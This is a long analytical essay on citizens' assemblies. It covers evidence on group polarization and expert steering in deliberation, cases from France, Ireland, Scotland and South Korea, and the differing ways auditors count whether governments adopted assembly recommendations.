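Members of other assemblies gave similar answers. Involve's *Summary of Participant Evaluations*, on an assembly about social care in Northern Ireland, reports that members rated the quality of discussion highly but thought that some people dominated it. In Scotland, no more than 5 percent of members said after any weekend that they had felt excluded or disrespected. But in recordings of the same assembly, some members say nothing for whole sessions. Perhaps they were content to listen, as one organizer suggested, but a questionnaire about feeling included would not have shown how unevenly members spoke.

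### Testing whether groups distort opinion

Critics of deliberation worry more about how group discussion changes opinions than about rudeness. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* describes group polarization, in which people who already lean one way tend to move further in that direction after talking to each other. Discussion might also make members' views more alike, or pull them toward the views of people with higher social status. Any of these effects could occur even if every member reported feeling respected.

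Researchers who helped develop the deliberative poll have looked for all three effects in 21 such polls. Sixteen took place in Britain or the United States, and the others took place in Australia, Bulgaria and China and across the European Union. The 5,736 members talked in 372 small groups about 139 policy issues and answered anonymous questionnaires before and after.

To measure the effects, the researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A group counted as homogenizing if the standard deviation of its members' opinions fell, and as polarizing if its average moved toward the nearer end of the scale. It counted as dominated if the average moved toward the view that its advantaged members held at the start. The researchers tested for domination separately for men, the better educated and the better off, and then for all three advantages combined.

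Suppose five people begin at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and finish at 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Their average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the group has polarized by 0.1. The standard deviation falls from about 0.14 to 0.09, so it has homogenized by 0.05. If the only men were the two who began highest, the group has also moved 0.1 toward male opinion. The table gives the actual results for 2,601 cases, each of which is one group's opinion on one issue. A negative number means opinion moved the opposite way.

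| Effect | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, four measures | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

All three effects were tiny on average, and two of them occurred in fewer than half the cases. The average member still moved by about a fifth of the scale, so these results were not due to people refusing to change their views. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each of the three individual measures.

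The slight moderation may be partly a statistical artifact. Everyone's answers contain some random error, so a group that looks a little extreme on the first questionnaire will tend to look less extreme on the second even if nobody has changed their mind. The other findings do not depend on this, and these data show little sign that group discussion regularly drives people to extremes.

It is less clear how far this applies to citizens' assemblies. Participants in a deliberative poll make no joint decision, and the organizers discourage shows of hands and announcements of who supports what. The researchers think these rules partly explain the good results, and note that other kinds of mini-public have sometimes produced strong versions of all three effects. Assembly members draft texts together and vote on them, so they have more reason to go along with an emerging majority.

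### Like-minded and mixed groups

Deliberative polls also mix their members into groups by lot, whereas group polarization should be strongest among people who already agree. The Finnish political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä surveyed people on immigration, divided them by whether their views were permissive or restrictive, and randomly assigned about 200 of them to discuss the subject in like-minded or mixed groups, each with a facilitator.

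People with restrictive views became more permissive on average, even in groups where everyone had started out restrictive. Group polarization would have made those groups more restrictive. Because people were randomly assigned to the different kinds of group, the result is good evidence that discussion among like-minded people does not inevitably make them more extreme. It is weaker evidence about why their views changed, because all the groups received information and had a facilitator, and some people may have given answers they thought the university researchers would approve of.

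In a large American experiment on fiscal policy, organizers randomly assigned people to tables at each of several town hall meetings, and researchers surveyed everyone before and after. Two people who arrived with the same opinions could therefore be seated differently, one among conservatives and the other among liberals, and any systematic difference between such people afterwards must have come from their table assignments. The researchers used a statistical model to separate persuasion from random error in the answers. People did influence one another, but the pattern again did not fit group polarization.

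The Irish abortion assembly is a possible counterexample. Its members mostly favored liberalization at the start and, as Farrell and colleagues found, favored it more by the end. But there was no identical assembly without discussion to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the table discussions caused the shift.

### What members learn

People Powered's review of 66 studies finds that assemblies "reliably" increase members' knowledge, their skills and their sense that they can influence politics. It makes a weaker claim about polarization, that assemblies "can" help people with more extreme views find common ground.

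The finding on knowledge is easy to believe, because members spend days listening to experts and researchers can test them on facts. But the review's standard is three studies per finding, and three surveys of satisfied members would meet it as well as three experiments. The review puts the total number of assemblies at well over 700, so it evidently includes juries, panels and polls, and much of its evidence probably comes from meetings far shorter than the Irish and French ones. People Powered compiled the findings partly to help readers argue for assemblies, which is a reason to treat the word "reliably" with some care.

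Members can learn about an issue without changing their opinions on it. In Northern Ireland, members learned a lot about social care, especially over the first weekend, but Involve found that their general attitudes to it hardly changed. Social care is less divisive than abortion, and most members may have wanted roughly the same things from the start.

Studies cited in Marina Lindell's chapter on opinion change suggest that when opinions change, the people who know least tend to move most. The Irish assembly fits this pattern if education is a rough guide to knowledge, since members without a degree were more likely than graduates to change their minds. They may have had more to learn, and they may also have deferred more readily to experts and better-educated members. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using a questionnaire that records only the change.

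### Reasons, facts and group pressure

Suppose a member says on a questionnaire that she opposes legal abortion at the first weekend and supports it at the fifth. Those two answers don't show why her answer changed. She may have learned that women were already taking abortion pills without seeing a doctor, and decided that a ban did more harm than she had thought. In that case her view of the facts has changed, but her moral view may not have. She may instead have heard an argument about the moral status of the fetus that she could not answer, or she may have got tired of being the only person at her table who disagreed.

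Muradova (2020), in *Seeing the other side*, adds a fourth possibility, arguing from evidence on members of the Irish assembly that people reflect more when they imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. A member who listened to six women describe how the Eighth Amendment had affected them would have found this easy. An opponent of abortion could object that this kind of reflection favors those who can testify, and that the fetus, whose standing was in dispute, could not do so.

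Researchers could separate these explanations better than they have. They could give one group the briefing papers and expert talks but no discussion, and compare it with a group that had all three. If both groups' views changed by the same amount, the discussion added little. Asking separate questions about facts and principles would also help. The member who learned about the pills should change her answer on what a ban achieves, but not on whether a fetus has a right to life.

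Group pressure is harder to separate from persuasion. Random seating helps, but a table with six supporters of a reform gives a member both more arguments for it and more people to disappoint. With recordings, researchers could check whether members changed their views after hearing a new argument, however few people made it, or according to how many people repeated an old one. They could also compare what members said aloud with how they voted in secret. The Irish ballots were secret, so members who felt pressure at their tables could still vote as they liked, but a secret ballot does not stop people from adopting the group's belief without examining it.

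Nobody knows how long such changes usually last. The figures on opinion in the Irish assembly stop at the end of the fifth weekend, and van der Does and Jacquet, who reviewed research on longer-term effects, found the evidence for most of them tentative. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking members again a year later, away from the group. If most had gone back to their old views, pressure would be one explanation. But they might have forgotten the arguments, so the researchers would also have to ask them to state the best case for each side.

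## Organizers, experts and politicians: how far they steer the result

Members can treat each other well and still follow a program that someone else has biased. The table lists seven points at which organizers, experts or politicians can affect the result, with an example and a common safeguard for each.

| Point of influence | A case | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The French climate convention's five themes all concerned energy use, so members hardly discussed nuclear power | Members can add subjects |
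| Options on the ballot | A South Korean commission restored an option its agenda group had voted to drop | People from opposing sides agree on the options |
| Speakers | Supporters of nuclear power stayed away from a South Korean debate | Balanced lists, plus speakers whom members request |
| Briefing papers | The Korean commission promised members notes on the legal problem with one option | Experts from opposing sides check the text |
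| Facilitation | Scottish facilitators offered new ideas more often than they asked for reasons | Training, and observers at the tables |
| Drafting help | French advisers wrote penalties into a text that members said had not come from them | Members approve the final wording |
| Voting format | French members had to accept or reject measures in blocks | Separate votes, under rules announced early |

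A balanced list of speakers works only if the speakers turn up. In late 2026 a South Korean commission began a public deliberation on the future of nuclear power. It planned a debate on 25 November between its expert members who wanted more reactors and those who wanted fewer. *찬반 갈등에 흔들리는 원전 공론화…시민 숙의에 던져진 과제는?* (옥, 2026) reports that the supporters of expansion pulled out at short notice, so neutral experts spent about three hours presenting both positions. A neutral expert can summarize an argument accurately, but has less reason than an opponent to look for its weak points. Rules about balance also don't prevent a side that expects to lose from damaging the process by staying away.

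한겨레21's *원전 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표* (2026) describes a dispute over the question put to the same deliberation, specifically whether to plan for 2040 or 2050. Reactors take so long to build that the choice of year affects how much new ones could contribute.

### An option restored in South Korea

Earlier in 2026, a separate South Korean deliberation on climate law led to a public dispute over what citizens should be allowed to choose. The Constitutional Court had ruled against the country's climate law in August 2024 because it set no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049, which the court feared would leave too much of the burden to future generations. Parliament had until the end of February 2026 to amend the law but began consulting the public only three weeks before the deadline, according to the Seoul daily *Kyunghyang Shinmun* (경향신문).

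The commission in charge first asked a 31-person agenda group to decide what the citizens would discuss. According to 경향신문's *‘볼록형’ 감축이 뭐길래···탄소중립기본법 공론화 반발 확산*, the group had five people each from civic groups, labor and industry, 14 expert advisers, and two ombudspersons for future generations. One question was whether the country should make most of its emissions cuts early, spread them evenly, or leave most of them to the 2040s, as industry preferred. After a debate at a three-day workshop, the group voted 15 to 5, with three unsure, not to offer citizens the last option.

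On 5 March the commission overruled the agenda group. Nine group members protested that the court had already ruled out pushing excessive burdens into the future, so the list given to citizens would include a possibly unconstitutional option. The commission's chair, Lee Chang-hoon, replied in 경향신문's *[단독]숙의 절차서 뺀 ‘후기 감축형’ 다시 선택지로…탄소중립 공론화 시작부터 ‘삐걱’* that the list needed adjusting to make the final result valid and the question easy to understand. He also said he had paid little attention to industry's views. Outsiders could not easily check this, because the commission had published few details of its meetings. 경향신문's *탄소중립 국회 공론화 “숙의 깨졌다”…의제숙의단 줄사퇴* reported that eight members of the agenda group, including representatives of both national union federations, resigned three days before the public sessions began.

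A panel of 300 citizens, with 40 more representing future generations, then spent four days on the subject. They answered a questionnaire immediately before and after.

| When to make most of the cuts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 51.2% | 77.9% |
| Evenly over the period | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| Later | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| Unsure (the remainder) | about 5% | almost none |

Restoring the option evidently led few people to choose it, since 2.1 percent is only six or seven people. It may even have strengthened the result, because industry could no longer complain that the commission had kept industry's preferred path off the ballot. Members also became more ambitious about the size of the cuts, though by less. Support for cutting faster than the global average rose from 24.5 to 35.8 percent. At the end, 39.1 percent wanted to match the average and a quarter preferred slower cuts.

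However, the result does not show that options have little effect. 경향신문's *‘탄소 나중에 더 많이 감축’…끝내 최종 선택지에 오른 볼록형* reports that the commission promised to accompany the options with graphs and an explanation of the court's ruling and the burden on future generations. A warning that an option may be unconstitutional will probably reduce support for it, so the 2.1 percent does not measure what support would have been without the warning. An extreme option can also make the middle one look like a reasonable compromise. The third path was on both questionnaires, so its presence alone cannot explain the change between them, but it could have affected the answers on both.

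It is also unclear what caused the 26.7-point rise in support for early cuts. About five points could have come from people who had been unsure. The rest could be due to the speakers, the discussion, the explanatory notes or news of the resignations, and there was no comparison group to help separate their effects.

### Thirty observers at the French climate convention

Members of the French climate convention worked with an unusually large number of outsiders. A governance committee of 15 set the agenda, invited the speakers and wrote the voting rules. The prime minister had nominated its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed the rest. Two convention members also sat on the committee in rotation. The convention also had technical advisers, lawyers and a group of guarantors who monitored the fairness of the process. This system, known as co-construction, made it reasonable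 to ask whether the proposals were still the members' own.

Giraudet and colleagues tried to answer the question by observing the convention from the inside. The governance committee invited researchers to apply only three weeks before the first session. At least 20 of the 30 observers attended each session, and five followed all of the proceedings. They could listen to discussions and take notes, but could not intervene or release early findings. Most of their recordings of the table discussions were unusable, so they relied mainly on written notes, questionnaires and voting data.

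The observers reported what they most agreed on. This reduces the effect of individual bias, but it could also leave out something only one or two of them saw, such as an adviser quietly discouraging an idea at a single table.

The researchers saw a lot of steering. The governance committee did not consistently explain why it had invited particular experts, or distinguish academics from advocates. Organizers did not always follow up when assembly members asked for certain speakers. Experts who disagreed usually spoke in turn, without a chance to challenge each other's evidence. Some advisers pushed measures or dismissed others, and facilitators did not always step in. One of the committee's co-chairs spoke as an expert, while other committee members and a guarantor told assembly members what they thought of some measures.

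Disagreement among members got less attention. The members received little training in how to deliberate, and facilitators who otherwise avoided conflict sometimes let them interrupt each other. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier version of the researchers' paper, described an emphasis on consensus that left "little room for expressing dissent".

Giraudet and colleagues nevertheless concluded that members remained fully responsible for the result. In their view, members generally chose the ideas and the experts worked out the details. The measures on buildings and European farm policy closely reflected expert opinion, but those on speed limits and the food industry differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested. Members also changed how the convention worked. The organizers had set up a group for questions that cut across the five themes, but the committee disbanded it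 after other members complained that it took active people away from their own groups.

In the last session, 63 members answered questions about the role each body had played. The table gives paraphrases of three of the statements and shows how many members agreed with each.

| Statement | Facilitators | Legal and technical advisers | Outside experts | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
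| Made it clearer what members wanted | 52 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
| Stayed true to members' aims when wording them | 52 | 38 | 22 | 28 |
| Suggested measures that were new to members | 10 | 16 | 27 | 7 |

Giraudet and colleagues take the last row as a sign that outsiders played only a limited part in proposing new measures. That seems generous, since more than two in five respondents said outside experts had proposed some, and a quarter said the same of the advisers. Members can reasonably take good ideas from experts, but this makes the division between members' ideas and experts' details less clear. Fewer than half of the members answered, and those who felt ignored may have been less likely to respond.

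### Doubts about the verdict

The members' revolt over the carbon tax is a leading piece of evidence for their independence, but the researchers may have contributed to it. During the outburst, one member said a question on the researchers' questionnaire proved there was a hidden plan to make the convention endorse the tax. The researchers had not tested the questionnaire beforehand. When they reread it, they agreed that a few questions could seem biased and reworded them.

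The research's favorable verdict was also not fully independent of the organizers, because Jean-Michel Fourniau, who co-wrote the article, sat on the governance committee. In his account of that work, he argues that anyone who wants to make citizens' assemblies permanent must deal with the power involved in steering them. The article criticizes the committee openly, so there is no reason to think he suppressed anything.

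More generally, members can resist only influence they notice. They could object to a session on the carbon tax because it was on the program, but they were less likely to notice when evidence was missing. The committee considered nuclear power settled because it already helped keep French emissions relatively low. Members who wanted to reopen the question would have had to find the time and the speakers themselves.

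### Were the members legislators?

Some political theorists who attended the convention go further than Giraudet and colleagues, arguing that the members acted as legislators in practice, though they had no such legal status. One of these theorists also co-wrote the article by Giraudet and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent where they agree about the experts.

The theorists point out that the prime minister had asked for legislative measures rather than general advice, and that members worked in stages much like a parliament's. They heard experts in committees, drafted proposals, and voted on any amendment that at least 20 of them supported. They also reviewed the lawyers' versions at an online meeting before the last session, where they could reject a legal text that misrepresented what they wanted if at least 15 members voted against it. They rejected 5 of the 95 texts.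 Only 68 members took part, so 15 votes was a fairly high bar.

This procedure came out of a dispute on the governance committee. Seven of its members came from CESE, the convention's host, and opposed letting citizens vote on the legal texts. They argued that the wording was the lawyers' work and should remain so. The other committee members thought citizens needed to approve the wording to make it their own. In the final session, members voted on each proposal and its legal version together.

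A disagreement in the housing group shows both the strength and the weakness of the theorists' case. Technical advisers had turned the group's recommendations into a 34-page text. Members who had read only the first six pages were already complaining about bans, fines and penalties that they said had not come from them. They accepted compulsion only after incentives had been tried, and were more comfortable applying it to institutions than to individuals. The advisers then corrected the text. Members were clearly reading closely and could win an argument with experts, but the advisers had changed the substance of a proposal while writing it up, and nobody knows how many smaller changes went unnoticed.

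The theorists also compare assembly members with elected politicians, who depend on officials and lobbyists but still get the credit for the laws they pass. The comparison is fair for technical help but less convincing for the agenda, because no governance committee decides what a parliament may discuss and whom it may hear. The theorists accept this, and regard the committee as a more serious threat to members' independence than the lawyers.

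Researchers could not attend the committee's meetings, and some of its members had interests of their own. Macron had suggested replacing CESE with a new chamber, so CESE needed the convention to succeed. The convention's final report recommends expanding CESE's role in public participation, which has little to do with greenhouse gases. It is unclear how this came to be included. The convention's members may have simply liked the institution that had hosted them for months, but the committee should have seen that the subject would raise suspicions.

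Later French conventions moved away from this model. An official from CESE told the committee running the end-of-life convention that members would not write a law, because the first attempt had caused so much frustration. In 2025, the head of the governance committee for a third convention, on schools, told members the same thing on the first day. Members who do not write legal text need less help from lawyers, but they leave the government more freedom to decide what their recommendations mean.

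Galván and Zografos (2023), in *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies*, found that members lost control mainly after the convention, when the government involved some of them in turning the proposals into a climate bill. Based on interviews and documents, they conclude that members had gained considerable power during the convention but lost it during this joint drafting, when political and economic interests imposed their own views.

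The two studies are compatible because they cover different stages. Members could have written their own proposals and then had little say over the bill that replaced them. But interviews about a single case cannot show what the bill would have contained without those interests, and ministers might have weakened some measures anyway for cost or legal reasons. The members' presence may also have made the bill look more like their own work than it was.

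### Politicians as members

Politicians could influence citizens more directly in Ireland's Constitutional Convention, because they made up a third of its members. Unlike the citizens, they had selected themselves. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) studied this arrangement using data gathered during and after the Convention. *People with Politicians*, a conference paper by Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, named the mixed membership as one reason for the Convention's success, at a time when deliberative bodies had rarely played a part in real national decisions.

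Mixing politicians with citizens might help, because a politician who has spent a weekend discussing a proposal understands it better and may defend it in parliament. But politicians are also practiced speakers with party positions to protect, and citizens may defer to them.

At least on same-sex marriage, the politicians' own votes did not decide the result. Even if all 33 politicians were among the 79 members who voted in favor, the citizens still supported it by 46 to 19. But the politicians may have persuaded some of those 46. Politicians who disliked the exercise may also have been less likely to volunteer, which would have made the group that citizens met unusually sympathetic.

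The Living Library's *Can politicians and citizens deliberate together* summarizes a study of a local mini-public. The study found that politicians' participation did not harm inclusion or the quality of deliberation, at least when they were a clear minority in each small group. The Irish tables, with two politicians and four citizens, probably met that condition. But the Irish evidence is observational, because nobody ran a second convention on the same questions without politicians. The later assembly on abortion had no politicians, but it had a different subject, different speakers and far more time, so comparing the two would not isolate the politicians' effect.

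### Testing the influence of experts

In the last session of the French climate convention, 92 percent of the 65 members who answered named outside experts as one of their most important sources, and 74 percent named the technical advisers. Many members said publicly that the opening presentation by the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte had radically changed their attitude to climate change. This evidence is also observational, and it does not show whether members who credited an expert had learned something true or had trusted a confident speaker without examining the argument.

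Researchers have to vary what members hear to isolate the speakers' influence. In March 2021, Finnish researchers did this in an online mini-public on measures to contain Covid-19. They tested whether members' views depended on an expert's field and on the order in which members heard experts from different fields. Members learned about the subject and changed some of their opinions, but neither the field nor the order had a systematic effect.

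This finding is reassuring for organizers who worry about which expert should speak first, but it does not show whether leaving out a point of view altogether would matter. It also concerned an emergency that members had lived through for a year, and people may be easier to steer on less familiar subjects.

Small experiments can also miss effects that matter. With 40 people in each of two groups, researchers would usually detect a difference only if it were at least about 0.6 standard deviations. That is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 2.5. A biased list of speakers could shift opinion by one point, enough to change a close vote, without researchers detecting it.

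Much of the other research compares cases that organizers designed for their own purposes. Roberts (2020) examined how three Scottish juries on wind farms used witnesses and evidence, and compared them with nine other juries on environmental subjects. This kind of study can identify problems that organizers repeatedly face, but it can't show whether different witnesses would have changed a jury's decision, because the juries also differed in many other ways.

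The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared the French climate convention with Climate Assembly UK, which met at the same time, and found that they produced quite different proposals. The two assemblies had different questions, but they also had different budgets (€6.7 million in France and £500,000 in the UK), and lawyers helped the French members.

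Organizers could test some kinds of steering much more easily, particularly the effect of which options appear on a ballot. The Korean commission could have given a random half of its 340 members a questionnaire that left out the disputed path. With 170 people in each half, it would probably have detected a difference of about 13 percentage points in support for early cuts, though not a much smaller one. The agenda group and the commission would then have had some evidence of whether including the disputed option affected support for the others.

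## Audits of recommendations: what governments did with them

The French government said it had carried out, or was carrying out, 146 of the climate convention's 149 proposals. The campaign group European Alternatives credited it with effectively implementing 15. Both counts could have been made in good faith, because auditors must decide what counts as carrying out a recommendation, how long to wait, and how to treat policies the government had already planned. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

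### From a report to a score

An auditor first splits an assembly's report into single recommendations. Scotland's Climate Assembly, which met online in 2020–21, produced 16 goals and 81 recommendations. In *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) audited only the recommendations. Broad goals are hard to trace because almost any later policy could be said to serve them. Even a single recommendation may contain two ideas, and the government may adopt one and ignore the other.

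For each recommendation, the auditor looks up the policy before and after the assembly reported, and grades how closely the later policy matches it. Most audits use some version of three grades: adopted, adopted in modified form, and rejected.

The last step, which many audits omit, is to ask whether the government would have made the same decision at the same time without the assembly. One Scottish recommendation shows why this matters. Members asked the government to support a network of "resource libraries", where people could borrow good tools instead of buying them. In January 2022, an initiative began work on a new government goal of more than 100 such libraries by 2025. But a 2016 government strategy already included reuse and repair hubs, outside organizations were working on a proposal before the assembly reported, and one of Einhauser's interviewees said the libraries were already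 due to go into a bill. Einhauser classed the case as too uncertain to call, whereas an auditor who only matched recommendations to later policies would have recorded a success.

Auditors cannot observe what would have happened without an assembly, so they have to infer it from documents and the accounts of people who were present. Pfeffer's (2026) dissertation on six European climate assemblies, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, uses a method based on Bayesian reasoning. Coders assess how likely the evidence would be if the recommendation had made a difference, and how likely it would be if it had not.

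Suppose an official testifies that an assembly tipped a decision. If officials would say this in 60 percent of cases where it was true and 20 percent where it was false, the testimony triples the odds that it is true. An auditor who started at even odds should now be 75 percent confident, but one who started at a 10 percent chance should be only 25 percent confident. Pfeffer's coders made these comparisons by judgment, without numbers, so their starting assumptions matter and are hard to check.

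### Forty-three or two

Berlin's climate assembly made 47 recommendations in 2022. The city government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of them, or 91 percent. Pfeffer and his co-authors found that two of the 47, or 4 percent, had changed a decision.

The difference comes almost entirely from the grading rule. The government counted a recommendation as taken up if city policy was in line with it. The auditors counted it only if the policy would have been different without it. The most common reason they recorded in Berlin for a recommendation having no effect was that it added little to what the city was already doing or planning. In several countries, official responses listed existing policies under each recommendation as if they were replies to it.

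The stricter rule is also biased, because it must have missed some real influence. Pfeffer's coders treated a government's statement that it had followed a recommendation as very weak evidence. If a policy changed in line with a recommendation but nothing else pointed to the assembly, they coded "no impact". They were particularly likely to miss influence where officials would not talk, and the team heard from 76 of the more than 450 people with inside knowledge it approached.

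### Seven figures for one convention

More researchers have audited the French climate convention than any other assembly. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, compared its proposals with the government's climate bill and executive measures in June 2021. He concluded that the government had accepted 10 percent unchanged, modified or watered down 37 percent, and rejected 53 percent. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that over the longer term 20 percent had been implemented and another 51 percent had been implemented in modified form. Pfeffer's team instead examined how many proposals had changed a decision.

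| Who counted | What counted as success | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| French government, 2021 | implemented or under way | 98% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | implemented, in full or modified | 71% |
| Courant | accepted, in full or modified | 47% |
| Pfeffer | changed a decision | 33% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | implemented without modification | 20% |
| Courant | accepted without modification | 10% |
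| European Alternatives | "effectively implemented" | about 10% |

The share of the convention's proposals adopted without modification rose from 10 percent in Courant's count to 20 percent in the later one, and the share adopted in any form rose from 47 to 71 percent. Timing probably explains much of the increase, because Courant counted before parliament had passed the climate law, while the later auditors could include measures adopted over several more years. Headlines about the convention often mix these two measures, comparing one auditor's strict figure with another's generous one.

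The rest may come from how each auditor distinguished modified proposals from rejected ones. The convention wanted to ban advertising that people have not chosen to see. According to a table published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the bill departed from this aim out of respect for free expression, free enterprise and property rights, but gave consumers, municipalities and media companies more ways to limit people's exposure. The table lists an item under this proposal as "partially implemented". A harsher auditor could reasonably have marked it "rejected", since optional controls are a different policy from a ban.

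*Nástroje deliberativní demokracie* (2026), a Czech thesis, avoids the problem of the headline figure by tracing ten proposals into the climate law. Most lost part of their original purpose, and the thesis rates the convention's effectiveness as "medium-low". Ten chosen proposals cannot give a rate for all 149, but the finding is consistent with the larger audit, in which modified proposals outnumbered intact ones by more than two to one.

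Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more effect than people generally assume, which is true if people assume it had almost none. The 71 percent figure does not measure influence, because it includes whatever the government would have done anyway. Comparing it with Pfeffer's 33 percent suggests that auditors can trace an effect for roughly half of the proposals that reached policy in some form. The estimate is rough because the two teams used different cutoff dates and Pfeffer's left some proposals unclassified for lack of evidence.

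### Scotland: ambitious proposals without effect

Einhauser judged 64 of the Scottish assembly's 81 recommendations more ambitious than existing policy and none less ambitious. Some were far-reaching, such as the call for every new building to meet the Passivhaus standard, which demands very low energy use for heating, or a Scottish equivalent. But a recommendation counted as more ambitious even if only part of it went beyond existing policy, and more than half of the 64 overlapped with what the government was already doing.

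She could not show that any of the 81 recommendations had changed a Scottish government decision, and she was fairly confident that 62 of them had not.

| Why a recommendation had no effect | Number |
|---|---|
| The government ignored or rejected it | 30 |
| The government would have done the same anyway | 10 |
| Part of it was ignored and part would have happened anyway | 22 |

The other 19 were too uncertain to classify and are more accurately described as "no effect shown" than "no effect", though Einhauser thought an effect unlikely for most of them. She did the coding alone and had six interviews and two survey replies, mostly from people who had helped to run or advise the assembly. The civil servants who wrote policy afterwards would have known more about its effects.

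Counting recommendations one by one can also miss an effect of the assembly as a whole. A Green Party representative told Einhauser that the assembly had strengthened the party's hand in negotiating its 2021 power-sharing agreement with the Scottish National Party, because the Greens could say that ordinary citizens wanted the same things. The representative had an interest in this account, since it presents the party's demands as the public's. Einhauser was moderately certain that the assembly had some influence on the agreement and on a strategy for heating buildings, but could not tie either to a particular recommendation.

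The interviewees gave several reasons for the lack of effect. Parliament had required the assembly by law, so the officials who had to respond to it had not asked for it. Forty-four percent of the recommendations lay wholly or partly outside the Scottish government's powers. Some interviewees suspected the government used this as an excuse, because it could have lobbied the UK government. Assembly members had also received little information about existing policy, and one interviewee estimated that about half of their recommendations matched something already in place or planned.

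### One exception among six

Einhauser's thesis came from the same project as Pfeffer's dissertation, so the Scottish row below does not independently confirm her result. Pfeffer's team examined 488 recommendations from six assemblies, using the interviews, the surveys and more than 400 documents.

| Climate assembly | Who initiated or commissioned it | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
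| France, 2019–20 | government | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | citizens and government | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | citizens and government | 1 (1%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | parliament | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | parliament and government | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | civil society | 0 |

About two-thirds of the recommendations were more ambitious than government policy. Only one was less ambitious: the German members rejected carbon capture and storage technology, preferring peatlands and forests. The task partly explains this imbalance. People asked for solutions to the climate crisis are unlikely to propose doing less, and they can leave out measures they dislike, as the French members did with the carbon tax. In Finland, where members assessed the government's own proposals, observers reported less ambition.

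More ambitious policy sometimes followed, but almost only in France. The clearest case is a French law that requires the country to halve the rate at which farmland and countryside are converted into roads and buildings, compared with the previous ten years, and to reach net zero conversion by 2050. Insiders said that the government had long been losing on this issue, and that the convention led ministries to accept the decision despite opposition from mayors and businesses. One thought the convention had moved the debate forward by ten years.

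Pfeffer attributes the French result to political leadership. Macron had made his "without filter" promise and ordered a new law based on the proposals. Journalists, campaigners and opposition parties then attacked the government whenever it weakened a proposal. By contrast, the British assembly had parliamentary sponsors but little support from ministers, and the German one was a private initiative timed to influence post-election coalition talks. In Austria, the Conservatives in the governing coalition dismissed the assembly as an unrepresentative project of their Green partners.

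The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one success and five near-failures. France also spent at least twice as much as any of the others, gave members lawyers to draft their texts, and convened the assembly after months of street protest. Six cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. Scotland's result is at least evidence against the idea that careful design is enough to give an assembly an effect.

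*The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 articles on mini-publics about climate and energy, and adds case studies from Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. It stresses that mini-publics need close links to political institutions and firm commitment from politicians. It also identifies gaps in the research, including on what mini-publics do for justice and accountability.

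These results look much worse than the figures the OECD published in 2020. Among the 55 mini-publics with implementation data, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of cases, all of them in 36 percent, and none in 11 percent. But the figures covered only a minority of known cases, probably those whose organizers had something to report, and did not separate what the mini-publics caused from what authorities already intended to do. Most of the OECD's cases were also short panels on local or practical matters, and WRI's *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* finds more influence at the local level than the national one. However, a town council that consults residents on a half-prepared plan can adopt most of their recommendations without changing much.

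### Which proposals survive

Cherry-picking is hard to detect from the adoption rate alone. A government that adopts half of an assembly's proposals might have chosen the best half or the half it already agreed with. Researchers can learn more by comparing the proposals it adopted with those it did not.

In a 2018 study, Joan Font and colleagues examined what happened to proposals from local participatory processes in Spain, a wider category than mini-publics. According to Einhauser's summary, proposals were more likely to be adopted if they cost less, challenged existing policy less, or came from higher-quality processes. If the same holds for assemblies, recommendations that change little are more likely to be counted as successes in a simple audit.

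In France, Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation. This complicates the Spanish finding, because incentives such as subsidies usually cost the state more than a ban does. French ministers may have worried more about opposition from the people a ban would affect than about the budget. An insider told Pfeffer's team that a proposal's fate depended only on whether opposition to it was fierce enough. Courant notes that the climate bill omitted some of the boldest proposals, including a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy cars.

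More detailed proposals also did better in France. Detail may help directly, since officials can put a finished text into a bill. By contrast, one of Einhauser's interviewees called the Scottish report "quite a long shopping list". But the convention's advisers may have given the most detail to proposals they already considered practical, in which case the detail reflected a proposal's chances rather than improving them.

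Some refusals are also justified. French officials told Pfeffer's team that certain proposals conflicted with the constitution or European law, were too vague to apply, or overlooked costs. Several complained that members had heard too little from business. A government that adopted every proposal would be giving an advisory body the power to legislate. The charge of cherry-picking is strongest when ministers accept only the convenient parts of an interdependent package, or drop a proposal without saying why.

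### Did the majority already want it?

Two assemblies in Ireland preceded large changes to the constitution, so the country seems to be an exception to this poor record. Oran Doyle and Rachael Walsh, two Irish constitutional lawyers, argue that recommendations advanced when the majority in parliament already wanted them. The Irish procedure makes this likely, because parliament has to pass an amendment before voters can decide on it. A government with a majority can therefore stop any proposal by doing nothing, as happened to most of the Constitutional Convention's recommendations.

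The argument can become circular. If the only evidence that a majority wanted same-sex marriage is that it held a referendum, no case could disprove the explanation. A fair test would use evidence from before the assembly met, such as manifestos, earlier parliamentary votes and politicians' private conversations. On abortion, that evidence is mixed. Fine Gael had promised only an assembly, which is as much a way to postpone taking a position as a sign of having one. If the assembly made politicians bolder, as Quill found, part of the majority for abortion on request may not have existed beforehand.

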